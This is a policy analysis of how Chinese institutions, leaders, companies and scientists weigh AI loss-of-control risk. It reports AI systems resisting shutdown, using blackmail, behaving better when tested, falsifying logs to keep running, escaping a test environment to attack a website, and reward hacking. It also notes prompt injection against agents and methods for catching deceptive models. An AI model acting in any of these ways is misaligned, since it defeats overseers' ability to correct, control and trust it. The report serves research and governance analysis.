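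The ranking of loss of control also depends on how the term is defined. Tsinghua CISS's *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025), a glossary of AI risk terms, found no established definition of *shikong* (loss of control) for AI in Chinese writing. It distinguishes two meanings: a system may fail to work according to set rules or people's wishes, or people may lose the ability to operate and manage it. An office assistant that deletes the wrong files would count under the first meaning, which makes *shikong* common and usually mild. CAICT seems to mean something closer to the second when it links loss of control to AGI. A committee that scored *shikong* without choosing between the two meanings could put it almost anywhere in the table.

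Chinese academics have proposed other ways to set priorities. *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to govern the risks of language models, sorts those risks into high, medium and low with a modified version of DREAD. DREAD comes from computer security and scores a threat on questions such as how much damage it would do and how easily an attacker could repeat it. These questions are easier to answer for frequent attacks than for a disaster that has never happened and may not involve an attacker.

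*从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng, 2025) is an article by a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Weng starts from "bottom-line thinking", an established party phrase for preparing for the worst, and asks readers to imagine an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. He recommends safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems that tolerate errors. On this approach, a low probability is a poor reason to postpone protection if the accident would be bad enough. One student's article doesn't show that the party accepts this argument for AI, but because it uses the party's own language, officials who wanted to give loss of control a higher priority could use his argument without sounding foreign.

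### Warning signs in current models

CAICT's 44-page January report, aimed at companies, does not rank risks by priority, but it contains evidence that could affect the earlier ranking. One paragraph describes "refusal to shut down" in advanced models. In an experiment by Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests. In an Anthropic test scenario, the company's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid shutdown in 84% of runs. CAICT also cites research in which models behaved more safely when they recognised they were being tested, which makes any safety test less reliable.

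Under CAICT's criteria from November, risks that already appear in current systems deserve more attention. Refusing shutdown and deceiving evaluators are arguably early forms of loss of control, so the technology behind it no longer looks entirely immature. However, researchers built these scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, and they could still switch the models off. Seven refusals in a hundred laboratory tests are also weak evidence of how often a model would resist its operator in ordinary use. CAICT leaves the question open. It treats shutdown refusal as a problem that models have now, and in the same paragraph it notes that research on superintelligence is moving from theory into early practice and cites a scientists' statement of October 2025 about the great risks. But in its closing remarks, it places AI that may become self-aware in the distant future.

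For the short and medium term, CAICT expects work on tracing the origin of AI-generated content, explaining AI decisions, managing AI within companies, and testing safety in particular industries. The report describes a global shift in attention from broad risks to those that hold back industrial use. It cites the Paris meeting of February 2025, which was called an "action" summit instead of a "safety" summit, and Britain's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. As a think tank under an industry ministry, CAICT has an obvious reason to welcome such a shift. The British change is also weak evidence for it, since an institute can concentrate on security and still study loss of control.

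CAICT nevertheless recommends precautions against deceptive models. Testers could mislead a model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use, so that it can't behave well only when watched. They could hide traps in ordinary tasks to find dangerous abilities the model conceals. They could monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. All three ideas come from Western companies and research groups. A company that followed this advice would be preparing for loss of control, even though CAICT gives that risk a fairly low priority.

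CAICT's own testing has been less consistent. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, looks back at the organisation's safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for AI models. The first version, in April 2024, tested for models' "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". The update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. CAICT's January report describes a redesigned benchmark with "frontier" as one of five areas, so the subject may be coming back, though published results would be better evidence of that than a heading.

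### What the AI Safety Governance Framework adds

The first two editions of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework name loss of control but don't rank it against other dangers. The first edition, from September 2024, described a future in which AI gathers outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to take control from people. It also warned that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The second edition, from September 2025, kept both warnings and gave more attention to open-source models. Defects in these models can spread to products built on them, and criminals can adapt the models for their own purposes.

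Naming a danger in the framework makes it legitimate to work on. Chinese researchers look for official support, so an engineer at a state laboratory who wants to study self-replication can point to the text. But the laboratory can't tell from the list whether to spend next year's budget on self-replication or on false content. The second edition also contains principles for grading risk by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely they use it. These principles help to compare one AI system with another, but not to decide which kind of danger should come first, which was CAICT's question.

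The framework is not binding, so a company that ignores its warning about loss of control breaks no law unless a binding rule contains the same requirement. Companies may also be free to ignore the technical standards that TC260 bases on it. The framework is therefore reliable evidence of which dangers its drafters recognise, but not of what the state will enforce.

Official sponsorship of an expert report is even weaker evidence of how officials rank these risks. In November 2025 the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published an AI safety report led by Zeng Yi and the University of Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. About 40 experts contributed. They warned of risks to "even human survival" and proposed international emergency plans that could suspend dangerous experiments and halt the release of models. But the official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary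 sessions barely mentioned AI. Concordia AI concluded that the conference's discussion of frontier risks was driven by experts, and not yet by the top political leaders.

### Xi Jinping on human control

*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), the official English text of Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, calls for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control". A month earlier, Premier Li Qiang had warned that humanity could lose control of AI if governments delayed regulation, according to an automated summary in OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026).

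Xi had already mentioned most of these tools in his Politburo speech of April 2025, but his warning then was less specific than the explicit aim of human control. Xi also mentioned "inherent and secondary" risks. Chinese technical bodies similarly distinguish dangers that arise inside a model from those that come from its use, and CAICT puts shutdown refusal in the first group. Xi may have borrowed the distinction from them, which would mean that specialists' work had influenced the text of a leader's speech.

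Risk was the second of Xi's four main points, after innovation and economic growth. The other two were cultural diversity and international governance. He also used the passage on risk to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a phrase that Chinese officials direct at American technology restrictions. Xi put both human control and access to chips under the heading of making AI secure and controllable and did not say which matters more, so specialists on either side can quote him.

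Xi's promises were about development. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, set up cooperation centres with six regional groups, and help 30 countries to use an AI weather-warning system. None of these pledges would help anyone to keep an advanced model under control. Speeches at international conferences usually offer the audience something, so the lack of pledges on safety doesn't prove that Xi was insincere about it. But he was more specific about economic cooperation than about loss of control, which he mentioned in one clause.

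The phrase "human control" still has some of the ambiguity of "controllable", because it doesn't specify which people should be in control. But concern about censorship alone would hardly explain a reference to *human* control, since China already had many established terms for political content.

### Chen Yixin on hostile forces

Chen published his article on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), a magazine run by the CAC. He begins with Xi's instructions. In the translation by Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, the first instruction is to treat AI as a strategic industry, and the second makes innovation the main driving force, with security as a baseline requirement. Chen then lists six risks. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a report on a Chinese finance portal, reproduces most of the list:

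1. Hostile forces could use faked videos, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict.
2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier, which endangers critical infrastructure.
3. Foreign intelligence agencies can collect more secrets, and careless Chinese users send sensitive data to foreign AI products.
4. Countries with an advantage in AI use export restrictions and closed systems to hold others back.
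5. Biased algorithms, misuse of personal data and unclear responsibility for automated decisions disturb social order, while laws lag behind.
6. AI is changing warfare, and whoever has the better algorithms will gain the initiative.

None of the six dangers is AI escaping human control. Almost all of them come from people using AI against China or keeping it from China. Even when Chen discusses the most advanced models, he is concerned with what other countries and organisations will do with them, rather than what the models might do without instructions. He names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that cyber conflict has entered a stage of fully automated attack and defence, with AI on both sides.

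Chen's warning about AI agents is similar. He mentions open-source agent tools nicknamed "lobsters" (龙虾), which became popular in China in early 2026, and says outsiders can take over their permissions to manage a device. The user then loses control to a human attacker rather than to the AI. The fifth risk comes closer to the scientists' worry, because automated decisions can leave nobody clearly responsible, but Chen treats this as a problem of law and public order. On warfare, he stresses the advantage AI gives to whoever uses it best, whereas the November 2025 arms control white paper called for keeping weapons under human control.

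Chen mainly fears that the party will lose control. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes him on the threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security", which in official usage means the party's rule, the political system and the ideas that justify them. *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, puts upholding the party's overall leadership first among his remedies, ahead of better coordination and a platform for supervising AI safety. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) similarly finds that Chen sees AI's risks mainly as matters of political control, technological independence, foreign threats and rivalry between states.

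Chen's job explains much of this. As minister of state security, he is responsible for catching spies and stopping subversion, and his lists of threats tend to reflect that. Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) summarises an article he wrote in April for *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal, about threats to China in general. He named six threats there too, with foreign-backed subversion first and competition over technology last. His AI article therefore gives political security the same place as his general list does. The AI article is strong evidence of how his ministry approaches AI, but much weaker evidence that the whole leadership has weighed loss of control against online rumours and judged rumours worse.

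Some of Chen's proposals could still help with loss of control. He wants more research on where AI is heading, scientific assessment of new technologies' potential risks, and an early-warning monitoring platform. A platform built to detect foreign bot networks would probably miss a model that behaves well only when someone is testing it. Chen's plan would cover that danger only if the platform's operators looked for it and had access to models before release.

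## Which AI risks do Chinese regulators and companies act on?

Chen's monitoring platform is only a proposal, but China already has binding AI rules, mostly for services that the public uses. The best known, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023. Later rules cover AI companions, ethics review and the labeling of AI-generated content. None of these rules explicitly requires a developer to show that people can keep control of an advanced model.

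### The binding rules

| Rule | Date | Main harm | Main duty | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | In force August 2023 | Forbidden political content, discrimination, false information | Keep such content out; services that could sway public opinion also need a security assessment and must register their algorithms | When a company offers the service to the public in China |
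| Labelling measures | In force September 2025 | People mistaking AI-made content for the real thing | Add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data | When a service generates the content or a platform spreads it |
| Companion measures | In force July 2026 | Emotional harm, above all to minors | Intervene when a user is in danger; offer minors no virtual partners | When a service provides continuous emotional interaction |
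| Ethics review measures | Issued April 2026 | Ethical risks of research and development | Have a committee review the project | Before the project proceeds |

The government combined the 2023 measures with advice to regulators to be lenient with developers. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance, says the State Council asked regulators to identify new risks, keep prohibitions narrow and avoid deterring good-faith innovation. The labelling rules are narrower still. Visible labels show people that a machine made a video, and hidden labels help platforms recognise the video after someone has copied it, but neither restricts what the machine can do.

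In the companion rule, regulators balanced protecting users against the burden on companies. The December 2025 draft would have required a person to take over the conversation in emergencies, for example when a user was thinking of suicide. The final text requires companies only to take "necessary intervention measures" and notify a guardian or emergency contact. According to Concordia AI, regulators dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. They also limited the rule to services that provide continuous emotional interaction, which exempts tutoring bots and office assistants.

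For minors, however, the final version is stricter than the draft. Companies must provide separate modes for different age groups and get parental consent for users under 14. They may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, or show them content that could lead them to imitate unsafe behaviour or develop extreme emotions. Regulators were therefore willing to burden companies when the harm was familiar and the victims were children.

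### Models that stay in the laboratory

The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public in China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. This exemption makes sense for a rule about harmful content, since a chatbot used only inside a company can't spread rumours to the public. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because a developer could lose control of a model it only uses internally.

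A Chinese company that trains a model and uses it only internally, to write code and run experiments, doesn't need a security assessment under the 2023 measures. The labelling and companion rules don't apply either, because the model produces nothing for the public and nobody uses it for companionship. But the model could copy itself to an outside server or break into another company's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. If a Chinese company's models did the same during an internal test, the authorities could investigate under hacking laws, but the rules on public AI services would not have required any check beforehand.

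Open-weight models raise a similar problem, since nobody can undo a release. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast discussion from July 2026, asks whether the Chinese government has any way to catch a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos before its developer publishes the weights. Moonshot, a Beijing company, had just launched its Kimi K3 model and was expected to publish the weights within days. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory would be the obvious place to test such models. But Paul Triolo, another contributor to Graylin and colleagues, found little public evidence that the lab has legal authority to demand early access to models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or other developers, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval.

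The ethics review measures partly close the gap. The industry ministry and nine other institutions issued them on 2 April 2026, and they cover universities, research institutes and companies, whether or not a project will lead to a public service. These organisations must each set up a committee to review AI projects before they proceed, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The draft required committees only "where conditions permit", a phrase the final version dropped.

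A committee could in principle stop a dangerous project before training starts, but its members will usually work for the organisation proposing the project, unless that organisation pays an outside centre for the review. CAICT and another standards institute still have to write the standards for assessing ethical risks. Until those exist, a committee might examine consent and data protection carefully without checking whether the model could resist shutdown.

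### Warnings about AI agents

Chinese regulators became concerned about AI agents in early 2026 because of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program and one of the "lobsters" that Chen mentions. Issue 26 of Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, describes the official response. On 5 February, the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned of "relatively high security risks" in some versions of OpenClaw. In mid-March, the national emergency response team, CNCERT, warned of malicious plugins, known software flaws and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which also warned that agents could spread misinformation. The phrase had more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.

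CNCERT's list included the risk that the agent may misunderstand what its user wants, which can happen without an attacker. This is a mild form of the scientists' worry about AI that pursues the wrong goal. The other risks on the list come from criminals or badly secured software.

TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March, chaired by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai laboratory. At its first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Four days later, TC260 published its six priorities for 2026, which were more ordinary. They include grading the security of AI applications, human-like services, data protection, guardrails and agent safety. Loss of control isn't on the list, though work on agents or guardrails could cover it.

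TC260's report on agents proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. The first is likely to be a general security framework. Others would cover testing agents, connecting them to each other, having several work together and classifying their uses. TC260 has also drafted a practical guide to OpenClaw, covering everything from installation to removal.

These standards could bring some engineering safeguards against loss of control into ordinary regulation, since the report's remedies include ways for people to intervene. But so far they don't regulate loss of control as a separate danger. A test for data leaks, for example, might not detect an agent that hides its mistakes. In work summarised by Concordia AI, researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile put ten advanced models into dilemmas where only a malicious action would complete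 the task. Eight of them misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. Some agents that expected to be shut down falsified their logs to keep running. The researchers designed these dilemmas to tempt the models, so the results are weak evidence of how models behave in everyday use, but they do show the kinds of behaviour a standard would need to test for.

Official statements may be changing faster than the standards. On 10 September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. Its warning carries more weight than a professor's, but it doesn't oblige companies to act.

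### The general AI law

China has no general AI law, and it is unclear whether or when it will get one. Legal scholars have written several drafts, but none is a government bill. Two groups, one at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and one around the China University of Political Science and Law, have worked on drafts for years. Early in 2026, both published articles calling for rules on extreme risks. The academy's article would require developers to monitor and assess their models throughout their life cycle and to prevent catastrophes caused by "technical loss of control or cascading failures". It extends these duties to agents.

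A third group, at Nanjing University, released a much shorter draft on 9 April. It would ban uses such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and impose stricter duties on high-risk uses, such as AI in courts, hospitals and critical infrastructure. Most of its categories depend on what people use a system for, which again makes it hard to cover a model that its developer has not yet used in any of these ways. However, the draft also mentions some capabilities that could cause "systemic risk".

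The same month, two articles in state media opposed a comprehensive AI law, objecting that it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. One argued that conditions were "not ripe". State media don't usually campaign against bills the leadership has decided to pass, so such a law was probably not close then. In October, Concordia AI was still writing about experts' drafts. The only recent change to a statute was a clause on AI in the revised Cybersecurity Law, and Concordia AI found that it introduced no new legal requirements.

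### What companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments collected by the industry alliance that CAICT helps to run. The text closely follows the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers from several countries made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. A second version in July 2025 put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, did not sign the second version, but this doesn't prove that it rejected the added lines. In February 2026, 13 companies signed a further set of commitments on agent safety.

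There is little sign that these promises have constrained anyone. AI Frontiers reported in autumn 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it also said compliance elsewhere was patchy. The central promise in Seoul was to publish a safety framework explaining which dangerous capabilities would make the company add protections or stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an American organisation that evaluates AI models, includes frameworks from Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, so American companies are not the only ones publishing them.

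The most detailed Chinese framework came from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, which published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025, together with tests of Chinese and foreign models. The tests cover seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and AI research without proper human control. For each risk, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross. A model in the green zone can go into routine use, while one in the yellow zone needs stronger protections and controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. Every recent model tested was in the green or yellow zone.

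*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) updated the tests in February. It added a self-replication test with limited resources and experiments on how agents change for the worse as they build up their own memory and tools. It also observed OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. This is research by a state-backed laboratory on loss of control in the scientists' sense. But a developer that gets a red result isn't legally obliged to stop, and the Shanghai laboratory is not an entirely independent judge because it also trains its own models.

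### GLM-5.3

Z.ai, a Beijing developer, is the clearest example of a Chinese company changing a release because of a frontier risk. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and arranged for vetted security partners to evaluate it before the release.

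The delay put Z.ai at some disadvantage, since it competes with other developers to release models first. But it lasted only two weeks, while OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking, with no two-week limit. Z.ai also acted on the risk of misuse by hackers, and nothing in the reports suggests that it was worried about the model acting on its own.

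Other companies have taken smaller steps. In October, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department, that Kimi's developer was curbing the model's use for cyberattacks, and that DeepSeek was working to reduce reward hacking by agents. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without properly doing the task, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes. It is one of the basic problems behind loss of control. It also makes products worse, so DeepSeek has a commercial reason to fix it whether or not it worries about catastrophic risks.

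### Concordia AI's monitoring

Concordia AI also regularly tests models from Chinese and foreign developers and gives them a Risk Index in four areas. Its first report, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, from late 2025, found that the highest index on record had risen over the previous year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. Because these are maximum values, a single high-risk model could raise them even if most developers were improving. The indices of the GPT and Claude families stayed low, while those of several Chinese families rose and then fell in some areas.

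The 2026 results are more troubling. Concordia AI announced in May that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety on loss-of-control risks had stagnated. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the monitoring platform three weeks before the August report, so changes in the tests may explain part of the increase.

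The May result is roughly what we would expect if companies mainly do what regulators ask. A company that has trained its chatbot to refuse political questions can use similar methods to make it refuse requests for attack code. Those methods help much less with making an agent behave the same way when nobody is watching. However, the monitoring also covers foreign models, so Chinese rules can't be the only explanation. Concordia AI also has a stake in the subject, since it co-wrote the Shanghai framework, has joined TC260's working group, and does work that depends on people taking these risks seriously.

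### What investors and executives say

Executives and investors in leading Chinese AI groups told the Financial Times that there was almost no serious discussion of catastrophic or existential risk inside their companies (Olcott, Leahy and colleagues, September 2026, published in Arabic by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan). One investor in two large language model developers reported hardly ever hearing AI safety mentioned at investor meetings. The subject had recently come up among researchers and at informal gatherings, but far less than in the United States.

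An executive at a Chinese AI company said that developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot want to build AGI but generally assume that an American company will do it first. In this view, that company will have to answer the ethical questions, and Chinese companies can concentrate on catching up and making money. This reasoning is risky even if the assumption is correct, because a company only a few months behind would have very little time to prepare and might not learn what precautions the first company took.

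The testimony is anonymous and comes from a handful of people. Investor meetings are also an unlikely source of information about safety research, since investors mostly ask about revenue. But Alvin Wang Graylin and colleagues heard much the same in Shanghai two months earlier. Graylin reports that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities, though it is gaining attention in some safety institutions. The agreement between the two sets of interviews strengthens the evidence, even if some of the same people may have spoken to both.

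Some founders have questioned the American warnings on the record. Dagens PS's *Kina tiger om AI-riskerna trots oron från USA:s techbjässar*, a Swedish report based on CNBC's coverage, quotes Ray Von of OpenPie, who called the publicity about American fears a little exaggerated. Another founder, Renjie Guo, said American companies issued warnings once Chinese companies had built superior AI, and he did not think the timing was a coincidence. OpenPie helps businesses use AI safely on their internal data, so Von's opinion is weak evidence of views at the companies that train the most advanced models.

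NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, which relays a Nikkei Asia report, describes Chinese developers releasing 16 models in a single month while Dario Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. A DeepSeek engineer rejected Amodei's idea because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. The engineer may be Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher whose blog post ChinaTalk translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, so the two reports shouldn't count as independent evidence.

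Liu does think about superhuman AI, and he fears that a few companies will keep the best systems for themselves. He continues his work partly because other companies would build the same models if he stopped, and he calls the competition a "cruel arms race". Executives may be right that catastrophe seldom comes up in meetings, but that does not mean nobody on the staff worries about where AI is going. Some employees of leading companies have also joined the unofficial talks with Americans, according to Olcott and colleagues.

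### Do weak rules mean weak concern?

China's rules on loss of control may be weak because the state doesn't care about the risk, but bad timing, a lack of testing methods or a lack of capacity to enforce stronger rules could also explain it.

Timing explains some of the pattern. Xi first spoke publicly about loss of control of AI in July 2026, although DigiChina notes that he had warned about future technologies in general at a Politburo session in January. The companion rule took effect seven months after its draft was published, so a rule prompted by Xi's speech could hardly have taken effect by the autumn. But TC260's framework had already described AI taking control from people in September 2024, and regulators can move quickly when they consider something urgent. China's first rules for generative AI took effect less than nine months after the launch of ChatGPT.

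Testing methods are also a problem. CAICT's redesigned benchmark includes deception and loss of control, but AI Safety in China found that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the benchmark. Companies also choose whether to take part; ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an invitation to register. A regulator can't sensibly require a model to pass a test that doesn't exist yet. But in 2023 the CAC made companies responsible for keeping forbidden content out of their chatbots' answers, even though nobody knew how to guarantee that. Officials could at least check the chatbots by asking them questions, though this works less well on a model that behaves differently when tested.

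Lack of capacity is the hardest explanation to judge. Several people told Graylin that American chip restrictions leave laboratories less computing power for safety tests. They also want the chips for other reasons, so this may be partly an excuse. The shortage of institutions is easier to confirm. Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, argue that China lacks adequate means to assess the risks of open-source models or track their spread, and they propose a permanent centre to do both.

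The CAC could impose some useful duties with almost no testing capacity. It could require developers to report very large training runs, or to tell it within a day if a model copied itself or resisted shutdown. None of the four rules in the table contains such a duty. This suggests that loss of control has been a lower priority than harmful content, and that limited testing capacity only partly explains the gap. Officials may care about loss of control but want more evidence before acting, or fear slowing down an industry that they believe is still behind.

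Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, argues in the firm's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously and is planning much more regulation. She thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on open-weight releases. She expects China would then close itself off, as it did during the Covid-19 pandemic, instead of telling other countries what had happened.

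## Why do some Chinese experts treat loss of control as urgent?

Several Chinese scientists think work on preventing loss of control has to begin long before anyone builds a system that could cause it, though they don't all expect such a system soon. Huang Tiejun, for example, has long forecast AGI for about 2045, according to Logogram. If learning to control AGI takes 20 years, a hypothetical figure, the work had to start by 2025, and a ministry that waits for the technology to mature will start too late. CAICT's three criteria don't account for this lead time.

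### The arguments of Yao, Zeng, Zheng and Fu

Andrew Yao's argument reflects his work on the theory of computation, for which he won the Turing Award. *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reports an interview he gave to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Yao said that AGI was arriving faster than expected and that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. A theorist can prove that a sorting algorithm will put every possible list in order, but nobody can prove anything comparable about how a large language model will behave, so developers have to rely on tests.

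A month earlier, Yao had warned that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," a remark MIRI quotes from the South China Morning Post. A model that can deceive its testers could pass a safety test and then behave differently in use. If AGI is also coming sooner than expected, developers have less time to find something better than testing. Yao concluded that safety governance must improve, adding that people everywhere could live better if it does. The weakest step in this argument is the claim that intelligent models *will* deceive people, because experiments in which agents falsified their logs show only that some models can.

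Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that giving it such reasons may take decades. In an interview in March 2024, he compared the gap in intelligence between superintelligence and humans to the one between humans and ants. On this view, a superintelligence could harm people without being hostile to them, just as a builder who destroys an anthill usually has nothing against ants. Zeng also told the Council that AI could cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term, so he doesn't treat the decades of work ahead as a reason to wait.

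Zeng made a more cautious version of the argument in April 2026, on the panel with Bernie Sanders, when he said that nobody has scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe enough to rule out catastrophe, or a practical method for doing so. This is easier to defend than the comparison with ants because it doesn't depend on predicting what a superintelligence would want. However, a lack of proof that something is safe doesn't show that it is dangerous. Zeng's argument works best as a claim that the people who want to build such a system should have to prove it is safe.

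Zheng Nanning gave his warning in a July 2025 keynote at the World AI Conference's main forum, which several ministries support. Most of the speech was about AI that understands goals and makes its own plans, and only one slide dealt with safety. According to Concordia AI, Zheng argued that AI already shows some capacity to improve itself, and that once it runs its own training, it will develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that companies and countries gain a temporary advantage by deploying AI quickly, but that haste tends to weaken human oversight and make systems harder to explain.

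Zheng's two points reinforce each other. If each model is better than the last at helping to build its successor, each generation takes less time, and people have less time to check it. A company that stops to check properly may fall behind its rivals. The argument depends on each model improving the next without much delay. If every improvement needs more chips and longer experiments than the last, progress could slow even with AI doing the research.

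Zhang Bo of Tsinghua thinks loss of control is already a problem. At a 2022 internet conference in Wuzhen, before the launch of ChatGPT, he said that researchers had expected to lose control of robots only once they were about as intelligent as people. Instead, he said, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about neural networks whose behaviour their designers can't reliably predict. Zhang has also argued that a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent, so complete obedience partly conflicts with intelligence. His definition of lost control is much broader than Zeng's, which makes it easier to say that it has already happened.

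Fu Ying's argument is about relations between states. In a February 2025 newspaper article, she urged the major AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks. The joint statements she has signed with scientists explain why rivals might do so. One compares AI with nuclear weapons in the Cold War, when governments and scientists coordinated to avert a catastrophe. Another describes AI safety as a "global public good" because the risks are global. By this reasoning, China and the United States share an interest in preventing the worst accidents, however much they compete elsewhere. A diplomat can accept this without thinking loss of control is likely, because an accident in either country could harm the other.

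If safety is a public good, even those who don't pay for it benefit, so each country has a reason to let the other do the expensive work. American caution, for example, helps a Chinese company by making the world a little safer and slowing its competitor. A shared interest in safety is therefore a reason to negotiate, but each side would also need a way to check that the other was doing its part.

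### From warnings to red lines

The scientists turned these concerns into proposals at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yao founded IDAIS in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu now at Tsinghua. Participants have met five times and issued a joint statement each time. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises the first four meetings.

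| Meeting | How the statement treats loss of control | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | An unacceptable risk if frontier development is uncontrolled | Shut down any system that crosses a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A possible catastrophe "within our lifetimes" | Five red lines; registration of large training runs |
| Venice, September 2024 | One of the global risks of advanced AI | Emergency agreements; developers prove safety to their own authorities |
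| Shanghai, July 2025 | A danger with early signs in current systems | Safety checks before and after release; red lines that others can verify |
| London, April 2026 | A future danger, behind cyberattacks and biological misuse | Testing and delayed release of models with dangerous hacking skills |

A red line is a behaviour or ability that no AI system should have, whatever the benefits. The Oxford statement, which CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* quotes, said that crossing one should lead to the immediate shutdown of the system and all its copies. But it left the lines to be drawn. The participants drew five of them in Beijing, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

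1. No AI system should be capable of copying or improving itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
2. None should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
3. None should substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
4. None should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
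5. None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The first line covers Zheng's worry about self-improvement, and the fifth covers Yao's worry about deception. Enforcing the other four lines also depends on the fifth, because a regulator can't tell whether a model is able to copy itself if the model can hide the ability. The second line would be the hardest to enforce, because people would have to agree on what "unduly" means for an agent that needs passwords, money and computing power to do its job.

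The Beijing statement asked governments to register AI models and training runs above a certain size or capability. Countries would lose access to global markets unless an international audit found their domestic rules strict enough. Developers would have to show that their models would not cross the lines, and they and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Registration would cover models that a company trains and uses only internally, which China's 2023 rules on public AI services exempt. Through the statement, some of China's leading AI scientists asked for registration of these internal models more than two years before Xi called for measures against loss of control, and Chinese regulators still don't require it.

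The signatories in Beijing included ByteDance's head of research and the chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. This is the organisers' own account of a private meeting, and the officials may have been polite without intending to adopt the proposal.

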